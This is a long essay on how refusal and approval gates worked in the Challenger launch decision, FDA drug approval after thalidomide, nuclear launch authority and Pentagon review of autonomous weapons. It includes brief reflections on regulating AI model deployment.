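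The managers relied on tests in which a ring still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it, which was more than twice the worst erosion in any field joint. But those tests measured how much rubber a ring could lose, and Boisjoly was worried about how slowly a cold ring would move. Mulloy made a more relevant argument, that rings had sealed in two tests at 30°F. Those tests used a test device, though, not an actual joint.

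McDonald, meanwhile, was still arguing with the NASA managers in Florida. He said he could see why they disputed the 53°F limit, but he understood that the motor was qualified only down to 40°F, and the forecast was far below that. Mulloy answered that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this asinine, since that much propellant would barely cool in several hours of extreme cold. The 40°F limit was the better argument for refusing to launch, because it did not depend on Boisjoly's disputed data.

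At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it. Witnesses later disagreed about NASA's part in the reversal. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, while Mulloy insisted that Thiokol itself had asked for the private discussion. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had changed its position at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

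### Who never heard of the refusal

Half an hour after the reversal, Mulloy and Reinartz told Aldrich by telephone that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy defended the omission by saying that Level III had raised and resolved the seal problem, and that the launch would not violate any criterion. Because NASA had never set a limit for joint temperature, he needed no waiver to launch with the joints at 31°F, and he did not think he had to report the argument.

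At five in the morning Mulloy and Reinartz told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had been concerned about the cold but now recommended launching. Lucas was not in the launch decision chain and did not tell anyone who was. Moore, Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas and the director of the Kennedy Space Center testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said that if he had known, he would not have launched below 53°F.

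A second contractor tried to object that morning. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice from the launch tower would damage its heat-protection tiles. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA knew that Rockwell thought it unsafe to launch. At the 9 a.m. meeting, one of them said that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich noted that the manager had not asked for a delay, and went ahead. The commissioners found that the ice had not caused the accident and that Rockwell's answer had been ambiguous, but they also criticised NASA's response. Aldrich could have removed the ambiguity by treating anything short of a plain "go" as a refusal.

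### Proving that a launch is unsafe

Boisjoly testified that a contractor normally had to show NASA that its hardware was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that it was not. Lund likewise said that he had always had to defend the motor's readiness to Marshall, and that he realised only days later that he had spent that evening looking for proof that it would fail.

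No engineer could have found that proof. The physicist Richard Feynman, another of the commissioners, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, because only one did. Boisjoly had a reason to think failure was more likely, but he could not say how much more likely. Under the usual burden of proof, this would have been enough to keep Challenger on the ground. Forty years later, NASA would not launch Artemis II until engineers had resolved a doubt about its flight termination system.

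A mistaken refusal would also have done little harm, because it would have delayed the launch by some hours or days and NASA could still have launched afterward. On the first call, Thiokol had suggested waiting until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy's remark about April concerned a permanent 53°F limit, which NASA could have debated later with more data.

### The five conditions

Hardy's remark shows that Thiokol's refusal was close to a veto, because he was not willing to launch over it. The default was therefore no launch for as long as the company held out. Thiokol gave way without being overruled, because it was refusing the customer on whom its contract depended. This lack of independence was the gate's greatest weakness. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the work to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem soon.

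NASA's safety staff might have had less to lose by refusing, but the Presidential Commission found that nobody thought to invite them to the teleconference, and they had no representative on the Mission Management Team. At Marshall and Kennedy, they worked under the managers whose work they checked. The chief engineer at headquarters, who was responsible for safety across NASA, had a staff of 20. One of the 20 spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

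The gate failed just as clearly on information, but the result on time is mixed. Thiokol's engineers prepared their charts in one afternoon, and Rockwell's had about an hour to assemble their work on the ice. However, more than twelve hours remained after Thiokol's reversal, and Aldrich could be reached by telephone. Enforcement was probably sound, since the launch could not go ahead without NASA's own officials, but it was never tested because no clear refusal reached them.

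### The Commission and Diane Vaughan

The commissioners put much of the blame on managers at Marshall who tried to solve serious problems internally instead of reporting them. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's own history, the commissioners concluded that the managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered another explanation, the normalisation of deviance, in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which came out on the tenth anniversary of the accident, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. Engineers find that a part is not behaving as designed, study the problem and decide that they can accept it. When something slightly worse happens, they compare it with what they accepted last time instead of with the original design, so each step seems small. Feynman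 had noticed the same habit and called it "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return made the next flight seem less risky.

Vaughan disagreed with the commissioners about the managers' conduct. In her account, the managers mostly followed NASA's rules and believed the joint was safe, and the engineers who objected the night before the launch had helped decide how much damage was acceptable. Boisjoly's opening chart is good evidence for her point about the engineers, because it also gave the reasons for continuing to fly. The unreported constraint fits her account less well, because Marshall broke a written rule in that case.

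The two explanations call for different remedies. If the commissioners were right, telling Moore and Aldrich everything would probably have stopped the launch. If Vaughan was right, better-informed officials might still have accepted the risk, because they would have judged it by the same relaxed standard. In August 1985, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of erosion. They called the lack of a good backup seal critical but said it was safe to keep flying. The Presidential Commission thought this briefing should have led to a repair before the next flight, yet NASA kept launching. Thomas's testimony supports the commissioners' explanation, but he gave it after the accident, when he could hardly have said anything else. Better reporting was necessary, but NASA also needed a reviewer who had not taken part in lowering the standard.

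### After Columbia

In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up during reentry, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers wanted images of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which drew on Vaughan's work, concluded that engineers once more had to prove that something was unsafe.

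The board called for an independent technical authority that would set the technical requirements, decide on every waiver of them, and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under that arrangement, Mulloy could not have waived his own constraint. NASA later appointed technical authorities for engineering, safety and crew health, who report separately from the programme managers. It also adopted a formal dissent process that lets someone who disagrees with a decision take the dispute to higher management, and ultimately to NASA's Administrator.

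With such a process in 1986, and with contractors' staff able to use it, Boisjoly could have required that his objection go to Reinartz's superiors, but he would have had to choose to do so. He testified that he saw no point in doing anything more that night, because he had had his say and managers were entitled to decide. The reform also leaves the final decision to the Administrator, who is responsible for NASA's schedule as well as its safety. A technical authority is therefore independent of the programme it reviews but not of the agency, and its refusal is not guaranteed under the five conditions.

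### Starliner and Artemis II

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on its first crewed flight. The propulsion system developed faults on the way, and NASA had to decide whether the astronauts should come home in the capsule. Boeing argued publicly that this would be safe. NASA decided against it, brought the capsule back empty, and returned the astronauts later in a SpaceX vehicle. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA, Boeing address findings from Starliner crewed flight test investigation* (2026) reports that the capsule's flight lasted 93 days instead of the planned eight to 14. Bloomberg's *Boeing Starliner Mishap Labeled One of Worst NASA Disasters* (2026) reports that the astronauts were away for nine months.

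In 1986 the contractor objected and NASA, its customer, wanted to launch, whereas in 2024 the contractor was confident and NASA refused. A customer can refuse more easily because it does not depend on the contractor for income. NASA also had another way to bring the crew home. The refusal was still costly, and NASA made it without requiring proof that the thrusters would fail. On burden of proof, at least, this gate worked better than Challenger's, which had left the objectors to prove that launching was unsafe.

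NASA's later investigation is a reason not to overstate that success. A team finished its report in November 2025, according to Space & Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation*. NASA published it the following February and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, which includes the losses of Challenger and Columbia. The investigators found failed hardware and gaps in how Boeing and NASA had qualified the spacecraft, and Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026) reported that they also blamed NASA's leadership and culture. The qualification gaps existed before the launch, so although NASA refused well in August 2024, it had already let two people fly in a capsule that was not ready for them.

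The dispute over Artemis II also concerned a decision made long before launch day. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, charred material broke off its heat shield in a way engineers had not predicted. NASA attributed this to gas trapped inside the material. It kept the same type of shield for Artemis II and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce stress on the shield. Critics, including former NASA astronauts, doubted that the agency understood the failure well enough to fly a crew with that shield.

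NASA had a case for flying, since its engineers had identified a cause and changed the flight to allow for it, which is more than Thiokol and Marshall had done about the O-rings. But as with the O-rings, NASA accepted a part that had not performed as designed, relying on an analysis of how much damage it could stand. NASA had already decided to accept the shield by the time the launch director polled her team on 1 April 2026, and everyone could truthfully answer "go" on the criteria in front of them. A safe return does not show that the critics were wrong, for the reason Feynman gave about the O-rings. Comparing the shield's actual damage with what NASA's engineers had predicted before the flight would provide better evidence.

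## Thalidomide and the change from automatic to explicit drug approval

The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had to show that it was unsafe. American drug law, by contrast, had required companies since 1938 to show that a new medicine was safe before they sold it. But approval was automatic if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, received an application to sell thalidomide, a sleeping pill that turned out to cause severe birth defects. She and her colleagues kept it off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete.

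### Approval by silence

The U.S. Congress (1938) barred anyone from selling a new drug across state lines without an effective application. The application had to include full reports of the safety tests, and it took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials postponed that date in writing, to the 180th day at the latest. To stop the drug, officials had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and issue a refusal before the application took effect. They could refuse if the tests showed the drug was dangerous or if they had too little information to tell whether it was safe.

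The FDA was therefore supposed to refuse a drug with weak evidence, but the drug would be approved if officials ran out of time. In recollections published by the FDA, Kelsey says that someone checked on the fifty-ninth day that a letter had gone out about any application that raised concern. She understood that the agency had once accidentally approved a drug by missing the deadline. Only twelve or thirteen medical officers reviewed new drugs, and several worked half-time.

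The staff could also avoid a formal refusal by declaring an application incomplete and listing what was missing, a step that the act's section on new drugs does not mention. When the company resubmitted the application, a new 60-day period began.

### Kelsey's review

The applicant was the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati. A West German firm, Chemie Grünenthal, had been selling thalidomide since 1957. Kelsey's supervisors gave her the application because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. The chemist on the review, Lee Geismar, could read German and found mistakes in Merrell's translations. The pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama, questioned how well the body absorbed the drug. Animals absorbed it poorly, so their survival at large doses was weak evidence of safety. Kelsey found that most of the thirty or so doctors' reports were closer to testimonials than to studies. On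 10 November 1960, as the first 60 days ran out, she told Merrell that the application was incomplete, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts.

Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking thalidomide for a long time. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in several telephone calls with her. In May she wrote him a letter, which he thought slightly libellous, saying that the company had apparently known of nerve damage and had not disclosed it forthrightly.

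The nerve damage led Kelsey to ask about pregnancy. FDA staff already knew of other drugs that harmed newborns, such as the antibiotic chloramphenicol, which newborns' livers could not break down. Kelsey reasoned that if a few months of thalidomide could damage an adult's nerves, it might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine months. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. It declined to run another study but offered to put a warning on the label. In September 1961 it brought its own investigators to a meeting with the FDA, where they criticised the agency. They stopped when someone asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because nobody had the data to answer.

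Merrell had hoped to be selling the drug by Christmas 1960 because sedatives sold best at Christmas, and Murray kept calling as the next Christmas approached. Kelsey recalled being led to understand that pressure was part of the job. In a memo to FDA officials, she warned that a reviewer under such pressure might find it expedient to give in.

On 30 November 1961, Murray told the FDA that Grünenthal was taking thalidomide off the German market because of a possible link with birth defects. Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

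The FDA's power to postpone the original application would have run out in early March 1961, almost nine months before Murray's call. Without the letters declaring the application incomplete, the agency would have had to refuse the drug formally and defend that refusal at a hearing. It might have won, because insufficient information was a legal ground for refusal. But it would have been arguing against a drug on sale in dozens of countries, using objections that Kelsey described as largely theoretical.

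Each letter also had to go out on time. Seven 60-day periods fit between Merrell's application and the news from Germany. If the staff had a 2% chance of missing any one deadline, they had about a 13% chance of missing at least one of the seven. After a single missed deadline, the drug would have been approved automatically, and Kelsey recalled that withdrawing an approval was a tedious procedure.

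Kelsey acknowledged that she did not foresee the deformities. Her blocking thalidomide is weak evidence of her accuracy, because a reviewer who blocked everything would also have blocked it. There is some evidence that she was more selective. The other application she received at about the same time was for an enema, and she concluded that she must have approved it because it reached the market. Her objections to thalidomide also became more specific as evidence arrived, and Merrell could have answered the one about pregnancy by doing a study.

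### Harm abroad and samples at home

Companies marketed thalidomide in 46 countries, and over 10,000 children were born with malformations, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). The drug damaged limbs, eyes, ears, hearts and kidneys. As many as 40% of the severely affected babies died in infancy, and nobody knows how many pregnancies ended in miscarriage. The dangerous period ran from about 20 to 36 days after fertilisation, when a woman may not know she is pregnant. Canada, where Kelsey was born, had approved the drug, according to her Los Angeles Times obituary (2015).

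Americans took thalidomide too, because the 1938 act controlled sales and left clinical trials almost unregulated. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that while Merrell's application was pending, the company sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Congressman Morris Udall told his constituents in *Thalidomide* (1962) that this was legal. Few of these doctors were doing research. Kelsey later learned that Merrell had told its salesmen to present the drug as virtually approved, and that some doctors were told not to bother much about records.

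The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States, about half of them to mothers who had obtained the drug abroad. US Thalidomide Survivors (2023), a group representing about a hundred people who believe the drug injured them, says that count is far too low. Kelsey did not claim that the count was complete. Doctors had kept poor records, and the FDA could not count stillbirths.

The recall was slow. In December 1961 Merrell warned only the thirty or forty investigators named in its application, and the FDA assumed that nobody else had the drug. The FDA asked for a full list in April 1962, received more than a thousand names, and began visiting every doctor. Merrell reported its recall complete on 20 July, nearly eight months after the news from Germany.

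Kelsey's refusal was strong on one of the five conditions, independence, because Merrell could complain about her but could not replace her. The default was wrong, since a drug was approved automatically unless the FDA objected. She had enough time only because she could restart the review period. She depended on Merrell for information, and it left out the nerve damage and how widely it had distributed samples. Her refusal prevented sales but did not remove the tablets doctors already had.

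### What Congress changed in 1962

Senator Estes Kefauver was already trying to pass a drug bill before the scandal, and the news about thalidomide revived it. Under the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, a company needs explicit approval before it can sell a new drug. The agency has 180 days, or longer if the company agrees, to approve the drug or offer a hearing on whether it can be approved. If officials miss this deadline, they have broken the law, but the drug stays off the market.

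Congress kept a deadline, which protects companies from an agency that never answers, but changed what happens when the agency misses it. Before 1962, an overworked reviewer could let a dangerous drug through by doing nothing, whereas afterwards doing nothing would delay a good one. A company can usually recover from a delay and has a strong reason to remind the agency that the deadline has passed, while the patients who would have taken a dangerous drug don't know there is anything to object to.

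The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. This requirement addressed ineffective drugs and would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. When experts later examined the medicines introduced between 1938 and 1962, they found fault with about 40%, according to the FDA.

The controls on trials were more relevant to thalidomide. Congress authorised rules requiring a company to submit its animal tests before giving a drug to people, and to get each investigator's signed promise not to pass the drug on. Doctors would have to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged this unfeasible or against the patient's interests. The head of the department that oversaw the FDA could also suspend an approval immediately if there was an imminent hazard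 to public health.

American drug law still allows automatic approval at one stage. A company may begin testing a drug in people 30 days after submitting its plans unless the FDA orders a hold. This is easier to defend than automatic approval for sale, because a trial exposes fewer people, investigators monitor them, and the agency can stop it. But the first volunteers still take a risk that the FDA has not had to approve explicitly.

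### Drug lag

If refusal is the default, a slow agency harms patients waiting for a good drug. Critics called the result "drug lag". Tantibanchachai reports that the average number of new single drugs fell by about two thirds, from 46.2 a year before the amendments to 15.7 a year in the following decade.

Congress intended some of that fall. If 40% of the earlier drugs were ineffective, a perfect test of effectiveness would have left about 28 of the 46. The actual figure was about 12 lower, which suggests that the loss of ineffective drugs alone does not explain the decline. This estimate is rough, because the 40% comes from a review of medicines on the market and may not hold for new single drugs.

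The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the amendments had done patients more harm than good, because they had sharply reduced the number of new drugs without much reducing the share that were ineffective. Critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962, that other countries had seen similar declines, and that the number of important new drugs had fallen less than the number of minor variations on old ones. A later comparison by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the productivity of pharmaceutical research had fallen in both Britain and the United States, but further in the United States, which suggests that the law caused part of the decline. Despite the criticism of his estimates, Peltzman's broader point holds that a regulator hears much more about its mistaken approvals than about its mistaken delays. People injured by an approved drug can be photographed and counted,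 while those who die waiting for one usually can't be identified.

How long a review should take depends on what the drug treats. If an extra year of review caught one disaster on thalidomide's scale in every 500 drugs, and each injured child counted as a death, the extra year would prevent an average of 20 deaths per drug. It would be worthwhile only if the delay caused fewer than 20 deaths. A year's delay to thalidomide would easily meet that condition. Murray argued that thalidomide was safer than barbiturates, which people used to kill themselves, and Kelsey saw a little truth in this, but patients already had other sedatives. A year's delay to the first effective treatment for a fatal disease, however, could cause thousands of deaths.

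In 1992, after years of protest by people with AIDS, the FDA set up accelerated approval for drugs against serious diseases. A company can get this approval by showing that its drug changes a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumour size that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. It must then run a further trial to confirm the benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails. Patients get the drug earlier, and the agency keeps some of the option value it would otherwise lose by approving on incomplete evidence. But the option is of little use if the company delays the trial or the agency is reluctant to withdraw a drug that patients rely on.

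### Aducanumab and the advisers' vote

Aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, went through this route in 2021. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because an interim analysis predicted failure. When Biogen analysed the fuller data, one trial showed a small benefit at the high dose and the other showed none. In November 2020 the FDA asked a committee of outside experts whether the favourable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and no member voted yes.

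The FDA approved the drug anyway the following June. It used accelerated approval because aducanumab removed amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on that rationale. Three of its members resigned in protest.

The FDA was entitled to do this, because the committee advises and the FDA decides. Its scientific argument also had some basis. Lecanemab, a later drug that removes amyloid, modestly slowed patients' decline in a large trial and received full approval in 2023. But the FDA had asked its advisers about one standard of evidence and then approved the drug under another, which made their answer easy to set aside. An organisation that wants advice can still commit to consulting its advisers on any new ground for approval before acting on it.

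The refusal with the most effect came from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. In 2022 it limited coverage of aducanumab and similar drugs, and paid for aducanumab only for patients in clinical trials. Medicare could not revoke the approval, but few patients could afford the drug without Medicare coverage. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab, and it ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit. The FDA therefore never got the evidence it had required as a condition of approval.

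### Recalling tablets and recalling software

Thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans through a gap that could easily recur with AI. A developer that requires approval only for public release may give the model to its own staff and selected customers before approval is required. Approval has to come before the first use that could do serious harm, whatever the developer calls that use.

Approval itself is harder to transfer from drugs to AI models, which is a problem for proposals to create a drug-style AI regulator. The FDA approves a particular compound, made in a particular way for stated uses. But a developer can retrain a model every few weeks, and customers can connect it to tools that nobody tested it with. The regulator would have to specify which changes require a new review, or a developer could get one model approved and then sell another.

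Something like accelerated approval could work for hosted models, because the developer can cut off access to them. The developer would have to supply the missing evidence by a fixed date, and an outside body could order a shutdown if it missed that date.

Provisional approval would not work for published weights, which are even harder to recall than thalidomide was. Tablets at least run out or expire.

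## Human decisions before nuclear launch and before fielding autonomous weapons

A drug regulator can treat the lack of an approval as a refusal, because a late approval usually does less harm than a dangerous drug. That rule is harder to apply to nuclear weapons. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after a mistaken launch, but a government that keeps the weapons to deter an attack also needs its enemies to believe that a launch order will get through, even after a strike on its capital. For autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, US officials decide much earlier, approving a type of weapon before any unit may use it.

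### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver called the problem of controlling nuclear weapons the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). A weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders its use, and must never work otherwise. Many measures that help with one requirement make the other harder to meet. A coded lock stops a thief, but also stops a loyal crew if the enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds the code.

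The two-person rule guards against insiders. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls, and each of the two people must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In an underground launch centre for America's Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A second launch centre must also send the command.

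This arrangement is much better at preventing an unauthorised launch than at letting crews refuse an authorised one. Five launch centres share a squadron of 50 missiles, and any two can launch them all, according to Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer. An unauthorised launch would therefore need at least four conspirators, but three crews could refuse a real order without stopping it. If each crew independently had a 50% chance of refusing, the launch would still go ahead about 81% of the time. The system is deliberately designed this way because a squadron that one frightened crew could disable would be a poor deterrent.

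A permissive action link is a lock on a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code held by higher authority. In 1960, members of Congress touring European bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with little to stop the allies from using them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons assigned to NATO forces. Even if two people agree to break the two-person rule, they cannot arm a locked weapon without the code.

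The protection a lock gives depends on how people handle the code. Blair said that the Air Force, worried about delay, kept the launch codes on its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. Blair's account deserves some weight because he worked in the launch centres in the early 1970s, but the contradiction remains. Until the 1990s, the Navy resisted locks that depended on an outside code, because a submerged submarine might lose contact with its commanders in a war.

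### The president's own order

These measures establish that an order is genuine, but they don't prevent a genuine order from being a mistake. Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, he needs nobody's agreement, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule him. He would normally consult advisers first, but the secretary of defense has no vote. He would then identify himself with a code from a card that he carries, and officers at a military command centre would confirm his identity and send the order to the crews.

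American officers must refuse an unlawful order, and some people treat that duty as a safeguard. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded U.S. nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in November 2017 that he would have refused an illegal launch order. When a senator asked what would have happened next, he said he didn't know. A president could dismiss the general and give the order to his replacement. The duty also doesn't cover orders that are disastrous but lawful.

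In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty in the Air Force, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him because it held that a launch officer did not need to know this.

Everyone below the president is bound by a strongly enforced approval requirement that defaults to no launch, but no one has a veto over the president's own decision.

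### Adding a second approver

In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before a president could use nuclear weapons first, the secretary of defense would have to certify that the order was authentic, and the attorney general that it was legal. A bill from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would go further and forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike.

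Option value makes the case for a second approver strongest when no attack is under way. Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president with news of incoming missiles and the president waking the military to demand a strike. In the second situation, nobody has to decide within minutes, and a mistaken refusal could be reversed the next morning, unlike a mistaken launch.

The objection that there is no time for a second approval is serious when an attack appears to be under way. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast much less, so after detection and briefing the president might have under ten minutes to decide. If each official has a 95% chance of being reachable in that time, requiring two approvers instead of one lowers the chance that the order can be given from 95% to about 90%. An enemy could also try to prevent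 retaliation by killing either approver. Advocates of a second approval therefore usually exempt retaliation, but the requirement then doesn't protect against false alarms, because a president who believes a false alarm thinks he is retaliating.

Opponents also argue that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, so neither Congress nor a cabinet officer may block his order. They also say that allies who rely on an American promise to use nuclear weapons first, if necessary, would trust it less. The constitutional question is untested. A more practical weakness of the Betts and Waxman plan is that the president can dismiss both officials who would have to certify his order. He would still have to find someone willing to sign, which would take time and alert other people. Congress would be far more independent of the president, but a vote would be too slow and too public for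 some emergencies in which he might want to strike first.

### B-59 and Stanislav Petrov

Two Soviet officers are often credited with preventing nuclear war by refusing. The evidence supports a more limited claim about each.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers trapped the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. Washington had sent Moscow a description of this signal, but the crew apparently never received it. The submarine's batteries were nearly flat, the air was hot and foul, and the crew had no contact with Moscow. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead.

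The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then talked with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, and with the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface instead. Svetlana Savranskaya examined this account alongside other Soviet recollections in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). Other submariners have doubted that Savitsky gave this order.

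Arkhipov recalled, in an account the National Security Archive published in English in 2022, that the greatest danger came after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew low over it, firing and shining dazzling lights, and for a moment the captain could have believed he was under attack. Neither Arkhipov's account nor Orlov's clearly describes the vote in the popular version of the story, in which three officers had to agree before firing and Arkhipov alone said no.

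It was not clearly a designed refusal either. The submarines were supposed to get Moscow's permission before using their nuclear torpedoes, but their commanders later disagreed about what they had been told in their oral briefings. No lock enforced the rule. Arkhipov was aboard B-59 as a brigade staff officer, not to guard the torpedo. If Orlov was right, the default was not to fire, but it held only because a calm colleague of high standing happened to be with an exhausted captain.

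On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre near Moscow that monitored the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that ground radar had shown nothing. He also told the journalist David Hoffman that he had a funny feeling in his gut. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

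Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to judge the alarm and report it, and people dispute what would have followed if he had reported an attack. Russia's mission to the United Nations stated in 2006 that no launch decision could have rested on a single source and that radar would have had to confirm the alarm. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has also doubted that Petrov's report would have led to a launch. The Russian government has an interest in describing its system as safe, but the absence of a radar signal would have been a real obstacle to a launch. But the alarm came less than a month after Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner, when the Soviet leadership was unusually afraid of an American attack. Nobody can know what it would have done with a confirmed warning.

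Petrov's post existed because someone had decided that a person should assess the satellites' output before it went further, but it was luck that Petrov was the one on duty. He said that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, while he had a civilian education. He also put the odds of a real attack at about even when he reported a false alarm. Another officer could have followed his training and reported an attack, so a system that relies on this judgment does not guarantee refusal.

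### Commitments to human control

Several governments have promised to keep people in nuclear decisions, in texts that differ greatly in how binding they are. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The word "informing" matters because it covers work like Petrov's. The United States, Britain and France made a similar joint commitment that year. These are policy declarations, which later governments may change.

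On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the two countries' leaders, but it is not a treaty. It does not mention the warning and analysis that would come before a decision, and it gives neither side a way to check the other's conduct.

The strongest American text is section 1638 of the defence act for 2025. It makes it US policy that AI "should not" compromise the principle of requiring positive human actions to carry out the president's nuclear decisions. But the section is only a statement of policy, with no penalty and nobody assigned to enforce it. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of putting AI into nuclear command systems. The United States and Russia voted against it.

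In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework under its National Security Memorandum 25 that forbade agencies to use AI to remove a human from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. That prohibition may have ended on 5 June 2026, when President Trump cancelled the memorandum "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, so it contains no explicit public prohibition to replace the old one. This is not evidence of a plan to automate nuclear weapons, since the 2025 act still applies and Trump also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters.

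A president who decided alone would satisfy all of these texts. They keep machines from making the decision but give no other person the power to refuse it.

### How the Pentagon approves an autonomous weapon

The American rules for autonomous weapons come closer to an approval process that several parties can veto. The Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone sent to find and attack any tank in an area is autonomous, while a homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is semi-autonomous.

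CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains that, contrary to common belief, the DOD directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive's glossary defines "unintended engagement" and "specific target group" but not "appropriate", so the reviewers have to decide what it means case by case.

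A proposed autonomous weapon needs senior review unless an exemption applies. The exemptions cover

- weapons that operate only semi-autonomously;
- systems that a person supervises and can stop, if they attack objects rather than people and defend a staffed base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack;
- supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way;
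- systems that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons or mines at all. The exemption for defensive systems is reasonable because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, and a mistaken shot at a missile is less likely to kill someone than a mistaken shot at a person.

Other weapons must pass two senior reviews. The first comes before formal development, which for a major programme begins when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that laboratory research, early prototypes and field experiments need no senior review. At the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They verify that the design leaves room for human judgement,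 limits attacks to the time and area the commander intends, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon can't stay within the intended time and area, it must break off the attack or ask the operator. The reviewers also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The second gate comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research chief, and the other two sign again. Testers must already have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to deceive it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Operators must have training and clear procedures for switching it off, and lawyers must have completed their review.

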